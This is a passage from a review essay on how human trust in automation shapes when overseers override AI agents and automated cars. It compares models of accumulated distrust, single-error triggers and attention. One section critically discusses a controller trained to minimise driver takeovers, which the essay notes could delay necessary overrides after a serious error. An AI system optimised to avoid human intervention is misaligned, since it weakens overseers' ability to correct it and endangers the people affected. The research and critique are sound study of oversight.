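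In that model, nearly all of a driver's trust carries over from one second to the next, but the small losses compound quickly. If 98% carries over each second, the effect of an event halves in about 34 seconds. By the end of a three-minute drive, many of the differences that Kamaraj and Lee's model still includes in its sum would have almost no influence in this one.

The model also treats differences in spacing or speed the same in either direction. A car that stays 20 metres further back than its driver would like adds as much distrust as one that follows 20 metres too closely. That seems reasonable if drivers take over out of irritation, but less so if they take over because they perceive risk.

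### Takeovers after a disturbance

Takeovers in the simulator clustered between 30 and 50 seconds, while the cars were recovering from a planned slowdown. An accumulation model can reproduce this. Suppose U is 0.05 for the first 30 seconds, then jumps to 0.6 when the vehicle ahead speeds up and the automated car responds differently from the driver. If d is 1, distrust reaches 15 at 30 seconds and then grows by 6 points a second. Drivers with thresholds of 40, 50 and 80 would take over at about 34, 36 and 41 seconds.

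A momentary trigger would produce the same bunching. If drivers took over as soon as U exceeded 0.3, they would all act just after 30 seconds, with some spread from their reaction times. In the example drives that Zhong and colleagues plot, U grows over time, so both the accumulated total and the latest difference were high when people took over. All participants also followed a vehicle that slowed and recovered on the same schedule, which makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart.

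Zhong and colleagues did not compare their account with a momentary trigger or with any other model of takeovers. This is unusual in traffic research, where 23 of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed compared an accumulation model with at least one alternative. The experiment shows that accumulated distrust could explain these takeovers, but it gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

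There is better evidence that something carries over from one event to the next. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compares two models of whether people take over when an automated car meets an incident. In one, a person's belief that the car can handle a given type of incident stays constant, while in the other it changes with their trust. The model with trust fit better, with a log-likelihood of −359 against −447, a much larger difference than a few extra parameters would normally produce by chance. Takeovers became less likely as trust rose. However, some of the improvement may come from lasting differences in how trusting people are, because a model with trust can capture those as well as changes within a person.

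### Evidence from real roads

Wang and Zhou tested an idea similar to Kamaraj and Lee's on their recordings of ordinary driving. They measured looming, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the distance between them. A car closing at 5 metres per second from 50 metres away has a looming of 0.1 per second and would hit the other vehicle in 10 seconds if nothing changed. They then simulated how a typical human driver would have driven over the preceding second from the same position. If the human would have braked enough to be closing at only 4.5 metres per second, at about the same distance, looming would have been 0.09 per second. Wang and Zhou call the difference of 0.01 excess looming.

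Wang and Zhou studied 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car began closing on the vehicle ahead. In 308 of them, the automation disengaged within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, even after accounting for the closing speed, the looming itself and how fast it was changing. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car approached less cautiously than a person would, even compared with equally urgent approaches. This supports Kamaraj and Lee's premise that people react to the difference between how the car drives and how a human would, although Wang and Zhou compared the car with an average of many drivers, not with the person at the wheel.

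The recordings offer less support for accumulation. Excess looming only slightly improved the model's ability to tell moments that led to a disengagement from those that did not, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding measurements of the cars' movements over the preceding second instead lowered the score to 0.745, though this extra history might have helped if drivers were adding up evidence over that second. However, excess looming already summarises one second of driving. No episode lasted longer than three seconds, so the analysis could not have detected distrust that had been building for the previous ten minutes.

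### A controller trained to avoid overrides

Zhong and colleagues wanted to reduce takeovers because of their effect on traffic. In their simulator examples, drivers slowed sharply after taking control. When the researchers simulated five human drivers following behind, the disturbance grew from one vehicle to the next. They therefore built a controller, trained on data, to follow the vehicle ahead in a way that drivers would be less inclined to interrupt.

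The controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. It chose an acceleration every tenth of a second. It lost points for a high U, for a collision, for exceeding 60 mph, and for any amplification of speed changes from the vehicle ahead to itself or from itself to the vehicle behind. Some of these aims conflict, because human drivers tend to amplify speed changes and a car that imitated them perfectly would do so too.

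After about 20,000 training runs, Zhong and colleagues tested the learned controller in 2,000 simulations. It led to over 12% fewer overrides than the controller from the simulator experiment and over 30% fewer than one based on data from real automated vehicles. It also reduced the disturbance to the traffic behind. In one example, the driver took over from the controller based on real vehicles after 24 seconds and from the one used in the experiment after 47 seconds, but never took over from the learned controller.

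The drivers in these tests were simulations, with parameters from the fitted accumulation model. The researchers held back a fifth of the parameter sets for testing, so the controller had not been trained on these drivers, but all of them followed the same rule and took over when accumulated U reached their threshold. Because training penalised U, a reduction in overrides was close to guaranteed. The result shows that the training worked, but whether real people would override the controller less often depends on whether the accumulation model describes them correctly. The experiment did not establish that.

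Drivers may also override a car less often because it makes mistakes that they are slower to notice or act on, not because it makes fewer of them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing interventions may limit drivers' freedom and affect safety. They reply that their method targets only unnecessary interventions, that drivers can still take over, and that when drivers do, traffic flows more smoothly than with the other controllers.

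This reply is partly convincing. The controller reduces overrides by changing how the car drives, and a car that keeps the distance a person would keep is often safer as well. But the scoring does not distinguish necessary overrides from unnecessary ones. U does not measure whether the car has interpreted the road correctly, and the collision penalty applies only once the distance to the vehicle ahead reaches zero.

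Some overrides are necessary. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show why, but following other vehicles in a more humanlike way would not help a car that has failed to detect the one ahead.

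Kamaraj and Lee's model implies that a smoother controller could delay an override after a serious error. Suppose the error raises U to 0.6, so that distrust grows by 6 points a second towards a threshold of 50. A driver whose distrust had already reached 40 because of the car's irritating behaviour would take over in under 2 seconds. If a smoother controller had kept distrust at 5, the same driver would take 7.5 seconds, and at 60 mph the car would travel more than 150 metres further before the override. A driver who reacted only to the error would take over equally quickly in both cars.

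## Evidence accumulation within a single decision to accept or override

Zhong and colleagues had at most one takeover per drive to fit. Researchers who study decisions lasting a few seconds can collect hundreds from each person, enough to estimate drift, threshold, starting point and non-decision time separately. They can then test which of these changes when people trust a system less. The accumulated evidence in these models resets before every decision, so the models describe how trust affects a single choice to accept or override.

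### How distrust could change one decision

Suppose an AI agent asks a programmer to approve a harmless command. In a two-threshold model, the programmer rejects it if the evidence falls to 0 and approves it if the evidence rises to 2. The evidence starts at 1 and drifts towards approval at 0.5 per second, with σ = 1. Reading the prompt and clicking take another 0.4 seconds. Distrust could change any of the four parameters:

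| Change to the example | Harmless commands rejected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 1.3 seconds |
| Drift halved to 0.25 | 38% | 1.4 seconds |
| Starting point lowered to 0.75 | 39% | 1.3 seconds |
| Approval threshold raised to 3, starting point still halfway | 18% | 2.3 seconds |
| Non-decision time 0.3 seconds longer | 27% | 1.6 seconds |

A lower drift and a lower starting point lead to nearly the same number of rejections, so researchers need response times as well as choices to tell them apart. With the lower starting point, rejections are faster on average than approvals, whereas with a starting point halfway between the two boundaries, both take equally long on average, whatever the drift.

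A higher threshold instead makes the programmer slower but more accurate. If the command were harmful and the drift were −0.5, the higher threshold would raise the share of rejections from 73% to 82%. A programmer whose distrust took this form would override bad commands more often and good ones less often.

### Advice to air-traffic controllers

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people, mostly students, to judge whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements over two days, half unaided and half with advice from an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each pair and saw the correct answer after each mistake. The researchers warned them that accepting bad advice would cost much more of their bonus than rejecting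 good advice.

Correct advice raised accuracy to 94%, from 89% on matching pairs without the aid, while wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Since the aid was usually right, people still did better with it, at about 92% overall. Those who gained most from good advice also tended to lose most from bad advice. Good advice did not make people faster, but they took longer to override bad advice, answering correctly after 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching pairs without the aid.

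To explain this, the researchers used a race model called the linear ballistic accumulator. It keeps a separate total for each answer and selects the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. Each total grows at its own rate, which is the counterpart of drift. Advice can make the total for the recommended answer grow faster or the total for the opposite answer grow more slowly. The researchers call these effects excitation and inhibition.

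Suppose two aircraft are safely apart, and a person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold of 10 points. The display adds 5 points a second to "safe" and 2 to "conflict", so without advice the person answers "safe" after 2 seconds. Then suppose the aid wrongly warns of a conflict. If the warning inhibits "safe" by 1 point a second, the person still overrides the aid, but only after 2.5 seconds. If the warning instead adds 1 point a second to "conflict", the override comes after 2 seconds. The slow overrides in the experiment therefore suggest inhibition.

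The fitted model was consistent with this. It contained a little excitation but far more inhibition, and the aid barely changed the thresholds. The researchers also tested a version in which the advice gave one answer a head start before the person had looked at the aircraft, and found no support for it.

The distinction matters for oversight because inhibition alone cannot produce an answer. If advice causes only inhibition, the person still has to get evidence from the display. With enough excitation, advice could raise a total to the threshold even if the person took in nothing about the aircraft. At 1.5 points a second, that would take under 7 seconds in the example, within the time allowed.

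In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time on the same kind of task. People trusted the less accurate aid less, and its advice had a smaller effect on their choices and response times. They treated it mainly as an adviser and accumulated little evidence directly from its recommendations. With the more accurate aid, they did accumulate evidence directly from the advice, and those who did this most also tended to report the most trust.

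Across this work, people rely mostly on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is better, according to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026). Advice acts on drift in both cases, but it can replace the person's own judgement only through excitation.

The correlation with trust is the most direct link in these experiments between what people say about an aid and how they process its advice. It does not show which came first, since people may report more trust in an aid because they noticed themselves following it. In the experiment with the 90% aid, trust ratings were not significantly correlated with how much the aid helped or hurt. However, with 24 people and the researchers' strict significance criterion, only a correlation above about 0.55 would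 have been significant.

### Reliability and takeovers in automated driving

Ding, Hu and colleagues, in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, fitted a drift-diffusion model to 7,200 decisions, 240 from each of 30 people. Participants watched a video of an automated car approaching an obstacle, then had six seconds to press a button for trust or distrust. A second video showed whether the car had succeeded. The car succeeded 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, depending on the block of trials, and the five scenarios increased in difficulty. Participants earned 10 points for trusting a car that succeeded, lost 10 for trusting one that failed, and earned 5 for distrusting one that failed. Trusting therefore earned more points on average only if the car succeeded more than 60% of the time.

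Averaged over the five scenarios, the fitted parameters were:

| Car's reliability | Drift towards trust | Threshold | Starting point (0.5 is neutral) | Share of trust decisions in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.42 | 3.1 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.68 | 2.1 | 0.52 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.47 | 53% |

Ding and colleagues emphasise drift, which rose with reliability in every scenario. At 50% reliability, drift also fell as the scenarios got harder, and in the hardest one it pointed slightly towards distrust. At 90% reliability, it hardly depended on difficulty.

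Changes in drift explained most of the effect of reliability, but the other parameters also changed. The starting point shifted towards trust as reliability rose, and the threshold was about 50% higher at 90% reliability than at 70%. If a higher threshold means more caution, people were oddly most cautious with the car they trusted most. Differences in noise may be part of the explanation. The model fixes the noise parameter σ at 1, so if people's evidence were less noisy in the 90% block, the fitted drift and threshold would both rise by the same proportion.

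The timing is a bigger problem. The fitted non-decision times average less than a tenth of a second, too short for someone to notice that the video has ended and press a button. Participants had probably made up their minds during the video, before timing began. The evidence they gathered then could show up in the model as a shifted starting point or a higher drift. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that judging a finished video differs from monitoring a moving car.

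Studying actual takeovers avoids this problem but raises others. In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues had 64 people supervise a simulated car that sounded a warning 150 metres before roadworks. Drivers who ignored the warning would crash into the barrier. Each driver took over eight times, at different speeds, by day and by night, and with streetlights closer together or further apart. Half of the drivers were experienced. Half of all the drivers read that the car had needed two human interventions in 1,000 kilometres of tests, and the rest read that it had needed nine, although the car behaved identically for everyone.

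In the fitted model, higher speed and closely spaced streetlights increased the drift, and experienced drivers had a higher threshold. The favourable briefing lengthened non-decision time by about a third of a second. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that drivers who believed the car was reliable monitored it less and were less ready to act.

However, they decided before fitting the model that the scene would act on drift, experience on the threshold and reliability on non-decision time, so any effect of the briefing could appear only in non-decision time. This arrangement predicted takeover times with an average error of 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds when all the factors acted on drift, which supports spreading the factors over several parameters. The comparison does not show that reliability belongs in non-decision time, because in none of the reported models did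 the briefing act on the threshold and experience on a different parameter.

It is also unclear how much the briefing changed trust. Sheng and colleagues measured perceived risk, which was almost the same in both groups. Every takeover followed a warning, so the drivers were deciding when to act and had little reason to consider whether to. The extra third of a second may have more to do with how closely people watch a car they trust than with how they judge it.

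### Advice labelled as AI or human

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, held the quality of advice roughly constant and changed its label. Participants saw an X-ray with a verdict on whether a bone was broken and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In one block the verdict supposedly came from an AI and in the other from people, who were fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. Each experiment had 46 usable participants, and the advice was right in roughly 60% to 67% of trials.

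People took longer to respond to advice labeled as coming from an AI than to advice labeled as human, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers fitted a race model and attributed the delay to a higher threshold for AI advice. The label affected neither how fast evidence built up nor people's general preference for agreeing. In the first experiment, people agreed with the AI about as often as with humans. In the second, when the bone was intact, they agreed slightly less often with correct AI advice than with correct human advice (88% versus 92%).

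The threshold effect is small, and the second experiment supports it only weakly. The estimated probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice ranged from 82% to 99% across the four comparisons in the first experiment, but was 82%, 31%, 70% and 83% in the second. A coding error also made the AI's advice slightly less accurate than the human advice in the first experiment. If the effect is real, it is a form of distrust that makes people check more carefully but does not necessarily make them override more often.

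In the experiment by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, students preferred an AI for factual questions and a person for personal ones, and the model accounted for this preference through differences in drift. The average threshold was also somewhat higher for personal questions (3.37 versus 2.94). But the model used a single starting point for all 30 scenarios, so the starting point could not have accounted for the difference between factual and personal questions.

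The researchers also report a correlation of 0.74 between drift and how strongly students preferred one source. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because students answered by moving a slider between the AI and the person, and its position determined both the strength of the preference and the choice used to fit the model.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What differed | Parameter that changed |
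|---|---|---|
| Strickland and colleagues, 90% reliable aid | Advice or no advice | Drift, mainly towards the opposite answer |
| Strickland and colleagues, 75% and 95% reliable aids | Reliability of the aid | Drift, directly from the advice of the stronger aid |
| Ding and colleagues | Reliability of the car | Drift, with changes in threshold and starting point |
| Sheng and colleagues | Description of the car's reliability | Non-decision time, by assumption |
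| van Maanen and colleagues | AI or human label | Threshold |
| Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas | Factual or personal question | Drift |

Drift has the most support, but these studies varied different things and called them all trust. Someone who has watched a car fail in half of its attempts has learned how likely the next attempt is to succeed, so it makes sense that this would change the drift. People learn little from an "AI" label about whether a particular verdict is right, though the label may make them want to check it more carefully. The results for drift and for the threshold may therefore both be correct, but for different kinds of distrust.

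Incentives probably matter too. The air-traffic experiment with the 90% aid penalized people heavily for accepting bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that people might process advice differently if the penalty were small. An AI agent's routine approval prompts may be closer to the low-penalty case.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Strickland and colleagues explain in their guide that a race model represents a bias towards one answer as a lower threshold for that answer, while a drift-diffusion model represents it as a shifted starting point. Two researchers could therefore report the same bias under different names. Strickland and colleagues add that experimental changes rarely affect only one parameter, so a model that allows only one to change may give a misleadingly simple answer. In *An expert guide to planning experimental tasks for evidence-accumulation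 modeling*, Boag, Innes, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) stress that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the model's assumptions and the task. The match is poor when people can decide before response timing begins, or when a warning has already indicated what to do.

An experiment could settle the question by varying reliability, labels and incentives in the same task and letting all four parameters depend on each. None of these studies did so.

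### From one decision to the next

These models treat trust as a setting that affects how someone makes a decision, but they do not describe how that setting came about. In the main air-traffic model, drift is the same on average whether the aid has just failed three times in a row or been right for the last fifty trials. A supplementary version let the effect of advice differ between the two days, and inhibition was weaker on the second. By then each person had received bad advice 60 times, which might have made them trust the aid less. But they had also become better at judging the aircraft themselves, so they would have needed the aid less even if their trust had not changed.

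Ding and colleagues' data contain clearer signs that something carries over between decisions. Nobody told participants how reliable the car was in each block, so they had to learn it from the outcomes. They must also have remembered more than the latest outcome. Participants trusted the car 99% of the time in the block where it was 90% reliable. If they had been reacting only to the latest outcome, they must have trusted it at least 90% of the time even after a failure. They would then have trusted it at least 90% of the time in the 50% block too, but they did so only about 53% of the time.

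This memory could be a running estimate of how often the car succeeds rather than accumulated distrust. Such an estimate would also produce high trust in one block and low trust in another, and it would stabilize once a person knew the car, however many more failures they saw. Distinguishing the two would require tracking the chance of an override from one failure to the next, but Ding and colleagues fitted all the trials in each combination of reliability and scenario together. In the 90% block, the car failed about eight times in 80 trials, and according to the fitted model, participants distrusted it on only about one of them.

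## The view that one striking error triggers an override

If a vehicle cuts in front of an automated car and a crash is imminent, the danger is reason enough for the driver to brake, regardless of how well the car drove last week. According to the momentary-trigger view, overrides in general are responses to what is happening at that moment, not to the agent's past performance.

### A rule without memory

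Let x(t) be how bad the system's action at time t looks to the overseer, and let c be the worst that the overseer will tolerate. The override then comes at time T:

T = the first t at which x(t) > c

An action that the overseer tolerates has no effect on whether they override a later one, so an agent that has made a hundred errors just below c is no closer to an override than an agent with a perfect record. If the actions are independent and each has probability p of exceeding c, the chance of an override at the next action is always p, and the average wait is 1/p actions.

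Suppose the programmer in the 20-minute example, whose agent got one action in ten slightly wrong, finds one mistake in 20 intolerable and keeps no running total. The chance p that an action triggers an override is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the average wait is 200 actions, which at ten actions a minute is again 20 minutes. But the standard deviation is about 20 minutes instead of 9, and 39% of overseers would step in within the first ten minutes, compared with 8% under accumulation.

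Someone who has just sat down at the screen can apply a rule like this as well as someone who has watched all day. It is also the right rule when one action can do lasting damage. For example, a programmer should stop an agent that is about to delete the only copy of a database, however good its record.

### Overrides and perceived danger

Driving provides the clearest examples. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios report that a 2022 study by He and colleagues found that drivers of partly automated cars take control when they perceive a high risk, such as a vehicle cutting in at close range. A cut-in lasts a few seconds, and a driver can judge it without knowing how well the car has driven before.

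But a close cut-in is mostly another driver's fault, so braking for one may have little to do with distrust of the car. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes work by Luo and colleagues in which the automated vehicle's own errors reduced trust more than external errors, such as other drivers' mistakes. A driver could therefore override the car several times in heavy traffic and still trust it as much as before.

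Danger also affects how people judge an error that is clearly the system's own. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. In the first, 33 participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 on 48 sequences of ten images. The AI missed people who were hard to see in some sequences and people in plain sight in others. Both kinds of miss affected the ratings, but people's position relative to the tracks had the strongest influence across the experiments. This was true even though an instruction video had explained that the AI could not assess risk and only had to detect people.

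How bad an error looks therefore depends partly on its possible consequences, even when the system has no information about them. Müller's participants were auditing image sequences and could not stop a train, so their ratings describe x but not the limit c at which they would have stepped in.

Single events and accumulation may also work together, with one event triggering each takeover and repeated takeovers leading a driver to stop using the automation altogether. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that individual disengagements can add up in this way.

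### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people drop automated systems for making mistakes comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers, and the task was to predict how successful business students had been, as a percentile of their class. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, and some did both, seeing the correct answer after each forecast. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. In two of the other studies, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, and people were shown ten forecasts.

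The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts about the students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and those about the airline passengers had 90% to 97% more. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four, this was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster.

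Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's forecasts. In all four studies, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model, while seeing human forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

People in these studies chose only once, after seeing 10 or 15 forecasts, and could not drop the model after a single error, so this result is weaker support for a momentary trigger than it looks. Most of the forecasts were wrong to some degree. In the first study, the model's average bonus of $1.78 out of $10 implies that it came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. Someone who watched 15 forecasts would typically have seen about 12 larger misses. Their choice could have reflected the worst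 miss, the sum of the misses or an estimate of the model's accuracy.

Some of the lost confidence was also justified. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. At its actual rate, it would get 6 right. People who had watched it expected 15, which was closer but still too high. Among people who had made forecasts themselves, expectations of human forecasters also halved, from about 17 states to 8. On this measure, people learned proportionally as much from human mistakes as from the model's. Their choice remains hard to justify, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

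Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues found a similar reluctance in three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students. The students ignored an automated aid even when they knew it made half as many errors as they did. Anyone who had counted both sets of errors fairly would have used the aid. Either a few memorable errors by the aid or a general preference for one's own judgement could explain this. In terms of Gao and Lee's model of plant operators, the aid's errors may have lowered trust while the students' own errors barely affected their self-confidence.

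### How general the aversion is

Dietvorst and colleagues ran their largest study as a replication because similar studies before the first airline experiment had given weaker results. The effect appeared again, but it was modest among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect predictions. In this group, 55% bet on the model if they had watched it perform, compared with 63% if they had not.

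Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, challenged the idea that people generally distrust algorithms. They argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to the widespread use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. This can be reconciled with the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, because people can favour an algorithm by default and still turn away from it after seeing it make mistakes. In that study, the control group, who had seen no forecasts, were more confident in the model than in human forecasters.

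How people respond to an error also depends on the options they have. Participants in the 2015 studies had to commit to one forecaster for all the remaining rounds. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People overseeing an AI agent usually have this kind of control, since they can reject one command and keep the agent. An error that would lead someone to abandon a forecasting model might therefore lead them only to correct an agent.

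### Errors on easy tasks

So far, x has measured how bad an error is, but the kind of error also matters. The best-known example is an error on something people find easy. Müller cites experiments from 2006 by Madhavan and colleagues, in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed either targets that were easy to see or targets that were difficult to see. People whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

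Missing an easy target did little direct harm, because people could see the target for themselves. If distrust were a running total of the harm errors caused, such misses should have added the least to it. They probably mattered more because of what they seemed to show about the aid's ability. People may reason that an aid that cannot find an obvious target must be useless for finding a hidden one.

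A single striking error can cause a large jump in belief. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is unfit for its job. A fit agent would fail a certain easy task 1% of the time, and an unfit one would fail it 20% of the time. On a hard task, the failure rates are 20% and 30%. One failure on the easy task raises the probability that the agent is unfit from 5% to 51%, while one failure on the hard task raises it only to 7%, and seven such failures raise it to 47%.

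Accumulation also explains the same jump, as one step in a running sum like the one in Wald's sequential test. The easy failure is 20 times as likely if the agent is unfit, so it adds 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the total, while each hard failure adds 0.4. The views differ over the seven hard failures, which bring the overseer most of the way to an override under accumulation but contribute nothing under a momentary trigger.

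How hard a task is for people can be a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which ChatGPT's performance on mathematical problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, even after seeing many results. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, unhelpful answers reduced trust and continued use more when they were further from what a sensible person might have said, although all the answers compared were equally uninformative. Two errors of the same practical size can therefore have different effects, and a model that counts errors or adds up their harm would not capture the difference.

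A newer experiment did not find the expected difference. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

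| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows the most someone should bid if they expect the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration. Bids were low from the start and fell by only 6 cents, although the observed success rates would have justified a fall of 20 cents. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about 1 cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

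The discrepancy may arise partly because some errors are easier to notice. In a detection task, people can overlook an aid's errors on targets that they cannot see themselves, so easy errors have more effect simply because people notice them. Anthis and colleagues showed participants every failure clearly and summarized the error rate, which would remove that difference. Drawing a simple diagram incorrectly may also seem less absurd than missing a person in plain sight. Easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did, which hints at the usual effect.

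The gradual decline in bids seems to fit accumulating distrust better than an override triggered by one error. However, the average bid would also fall gradually if each error had some chance of making a person lose all trust at once. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the first.

### The first failure

Several experiments suggest that the first failure changes trust more than later ones do, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise an automated process with an aid that identified faults. The groups differed in how long the aid worked before it failed and in whether that failure was the first or the second. Failures had a stronger effect than correct recommendations on people's trust and on how carefully they checked the aid.

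Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) measured people's trust in a robot across three failures in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Each of the 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles with the robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot worked properly in the first, third and fifth puzzles and failed in the second, fourth and sixth. When it failed, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if holding the piece. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It then stayed at about that level, with no significant change between the second and third failures.

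If each failure had removed the same amount of trust and none of it had returned, trust would have fallen to about 4.7 after the second failure and 3.8 after the third. The actual ratings are close to what a memoryless rule would produce, because someone who judges only the latest failure gives similar ratings after each one. But trust may also have recovered during the puzzles without failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues did not measure trust after the third and fifth puzzles, so a memoryless rule and a leaky total that rose and fell would look the same in their data.

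Their analysis of severity gives the momentary view more support, but not full support. Participants considered the wrong placement and the failed grasp more severe than the freeze. The severity of the current failure had by far the largest effect on trust, but the severity of the previous failure also mattered. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure damages trust more after a mild one, because the mild failure has led people to expect better. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the interaction between current and previous severity was not statistically significant.

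The robot's response to its own failure also affected trust. When it acknowledged a wrong placement or a failed grasp, it kept more trust than when it said nothing, whether it fixed the problem itself or asked for help. Acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference. The same mechanical error can therefore fall above or below an overseer's limit, depending on how the robot responds in the next few seconds. However, participants could not stop the robot, so the experiment measured trust and not overrides.

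*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006) also found lower trust when errors had occurred more recently. A leak in the accumulated total would explain this, since older errors would count for less. A faster leak makes accumulation more like a momentary trigger, and the two are identical if the whole total leaks away between observations.

### A large error as a large step

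Supporters of accumulation have a simple reply to most of this evidence: a shocking error is a large step, and a large enough step crosses the threshold by itself. In symbols, the total after the nth observation is

D(n) = D(n − 1) + g(x(n))

where g converts the badness of an observation into distrust. Suppose g is zero for anything up to c and equal to the whole threshold for anything worse. Tolerated errors then add nothing, the first intolerable one causes an override, and the accumulation model has become the momentary trigger.

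The reply is correct, but it makes accumulation almost impossible to refute. Suppose a programmer has a threshold of 10 points and has seen six slips worth 1 point each when the agent deletes a folder, and the programmer then stops the agent. The slips were necessary for the override if the deletion was worth 4 points, but irrelevant if it was worth 12. A researcher who assigns the value afterwards can make the model fit by choosing any number from 4 upwards.

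Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the step sizes in advance. They could show the deletion to people who have no history with the agent and count how many stop the agent at once. If few do, the deletion adds less distrust than most people's threshold for overriding. Accumulation would then predict more overrides when the same deletion follows a run of slips, while a momentary trigger would predict no difference. Several direct tests of the two views are based on these differing predictions.

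Supporters of the momentary trigger need to be equally careful about what they include in x. If an error counts as worse because the overseer had come to expect better, or because it confirms an earlier suspicion, then the past influences the override through x. Supporters could explain both the first-failure effect and the carry-over that Tabatabaei and colleagues found in this way, but their theory would then no longer be memoryless.

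Unusually, Kamaraj and Lee's model of drivers limits the size of each step, because U cannot go much above 1. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, a driver would take over only after about five seconds of the worst possible driving, which is too slow for a close cut-in. To react in time, the driver would need either a much larger step for danger or a separate trigger that bypasses the total.

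## The view that attention, habit and effort decide overrides

On the third view, when someone overrides an agent depends mainly on whether they are watching, how much effort stepping in takes and what has become routine. The accumulation and momentary-trigger views both assume that the overseer sees the agent's errors. But someone who answers email while an agent works will miss many of them, and someone who has clicked "approve" forty times in an hour may not take in the next command.

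This view can also explain why the programmer let six slips go and stopped the agent at the seventh. Suppose the programmer stops the agent at the first slip they notice, but is busy and notices only one slip in seven. On average, the override will come at the seventh slip, even though the programmer has accumulated no distrust and the seventh slip was no worse than the rest. The colleague who let the agent run all afternoon may have had the same mistakes on the screen but been busier and noticed none of them.

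The chance that a person overrides a bad action is q × r, where q is the chance that they notice the action and r is the chance that they override it once they have noticed it. The momentary-trigger view is about r. The experiments that follow suggest q is often low.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related failures. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of examining the information oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to do nothing because the automation gave no warning (an omission error).

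Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Distrust alone does not explain this effect, because adding a task does not change how well the automation works. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

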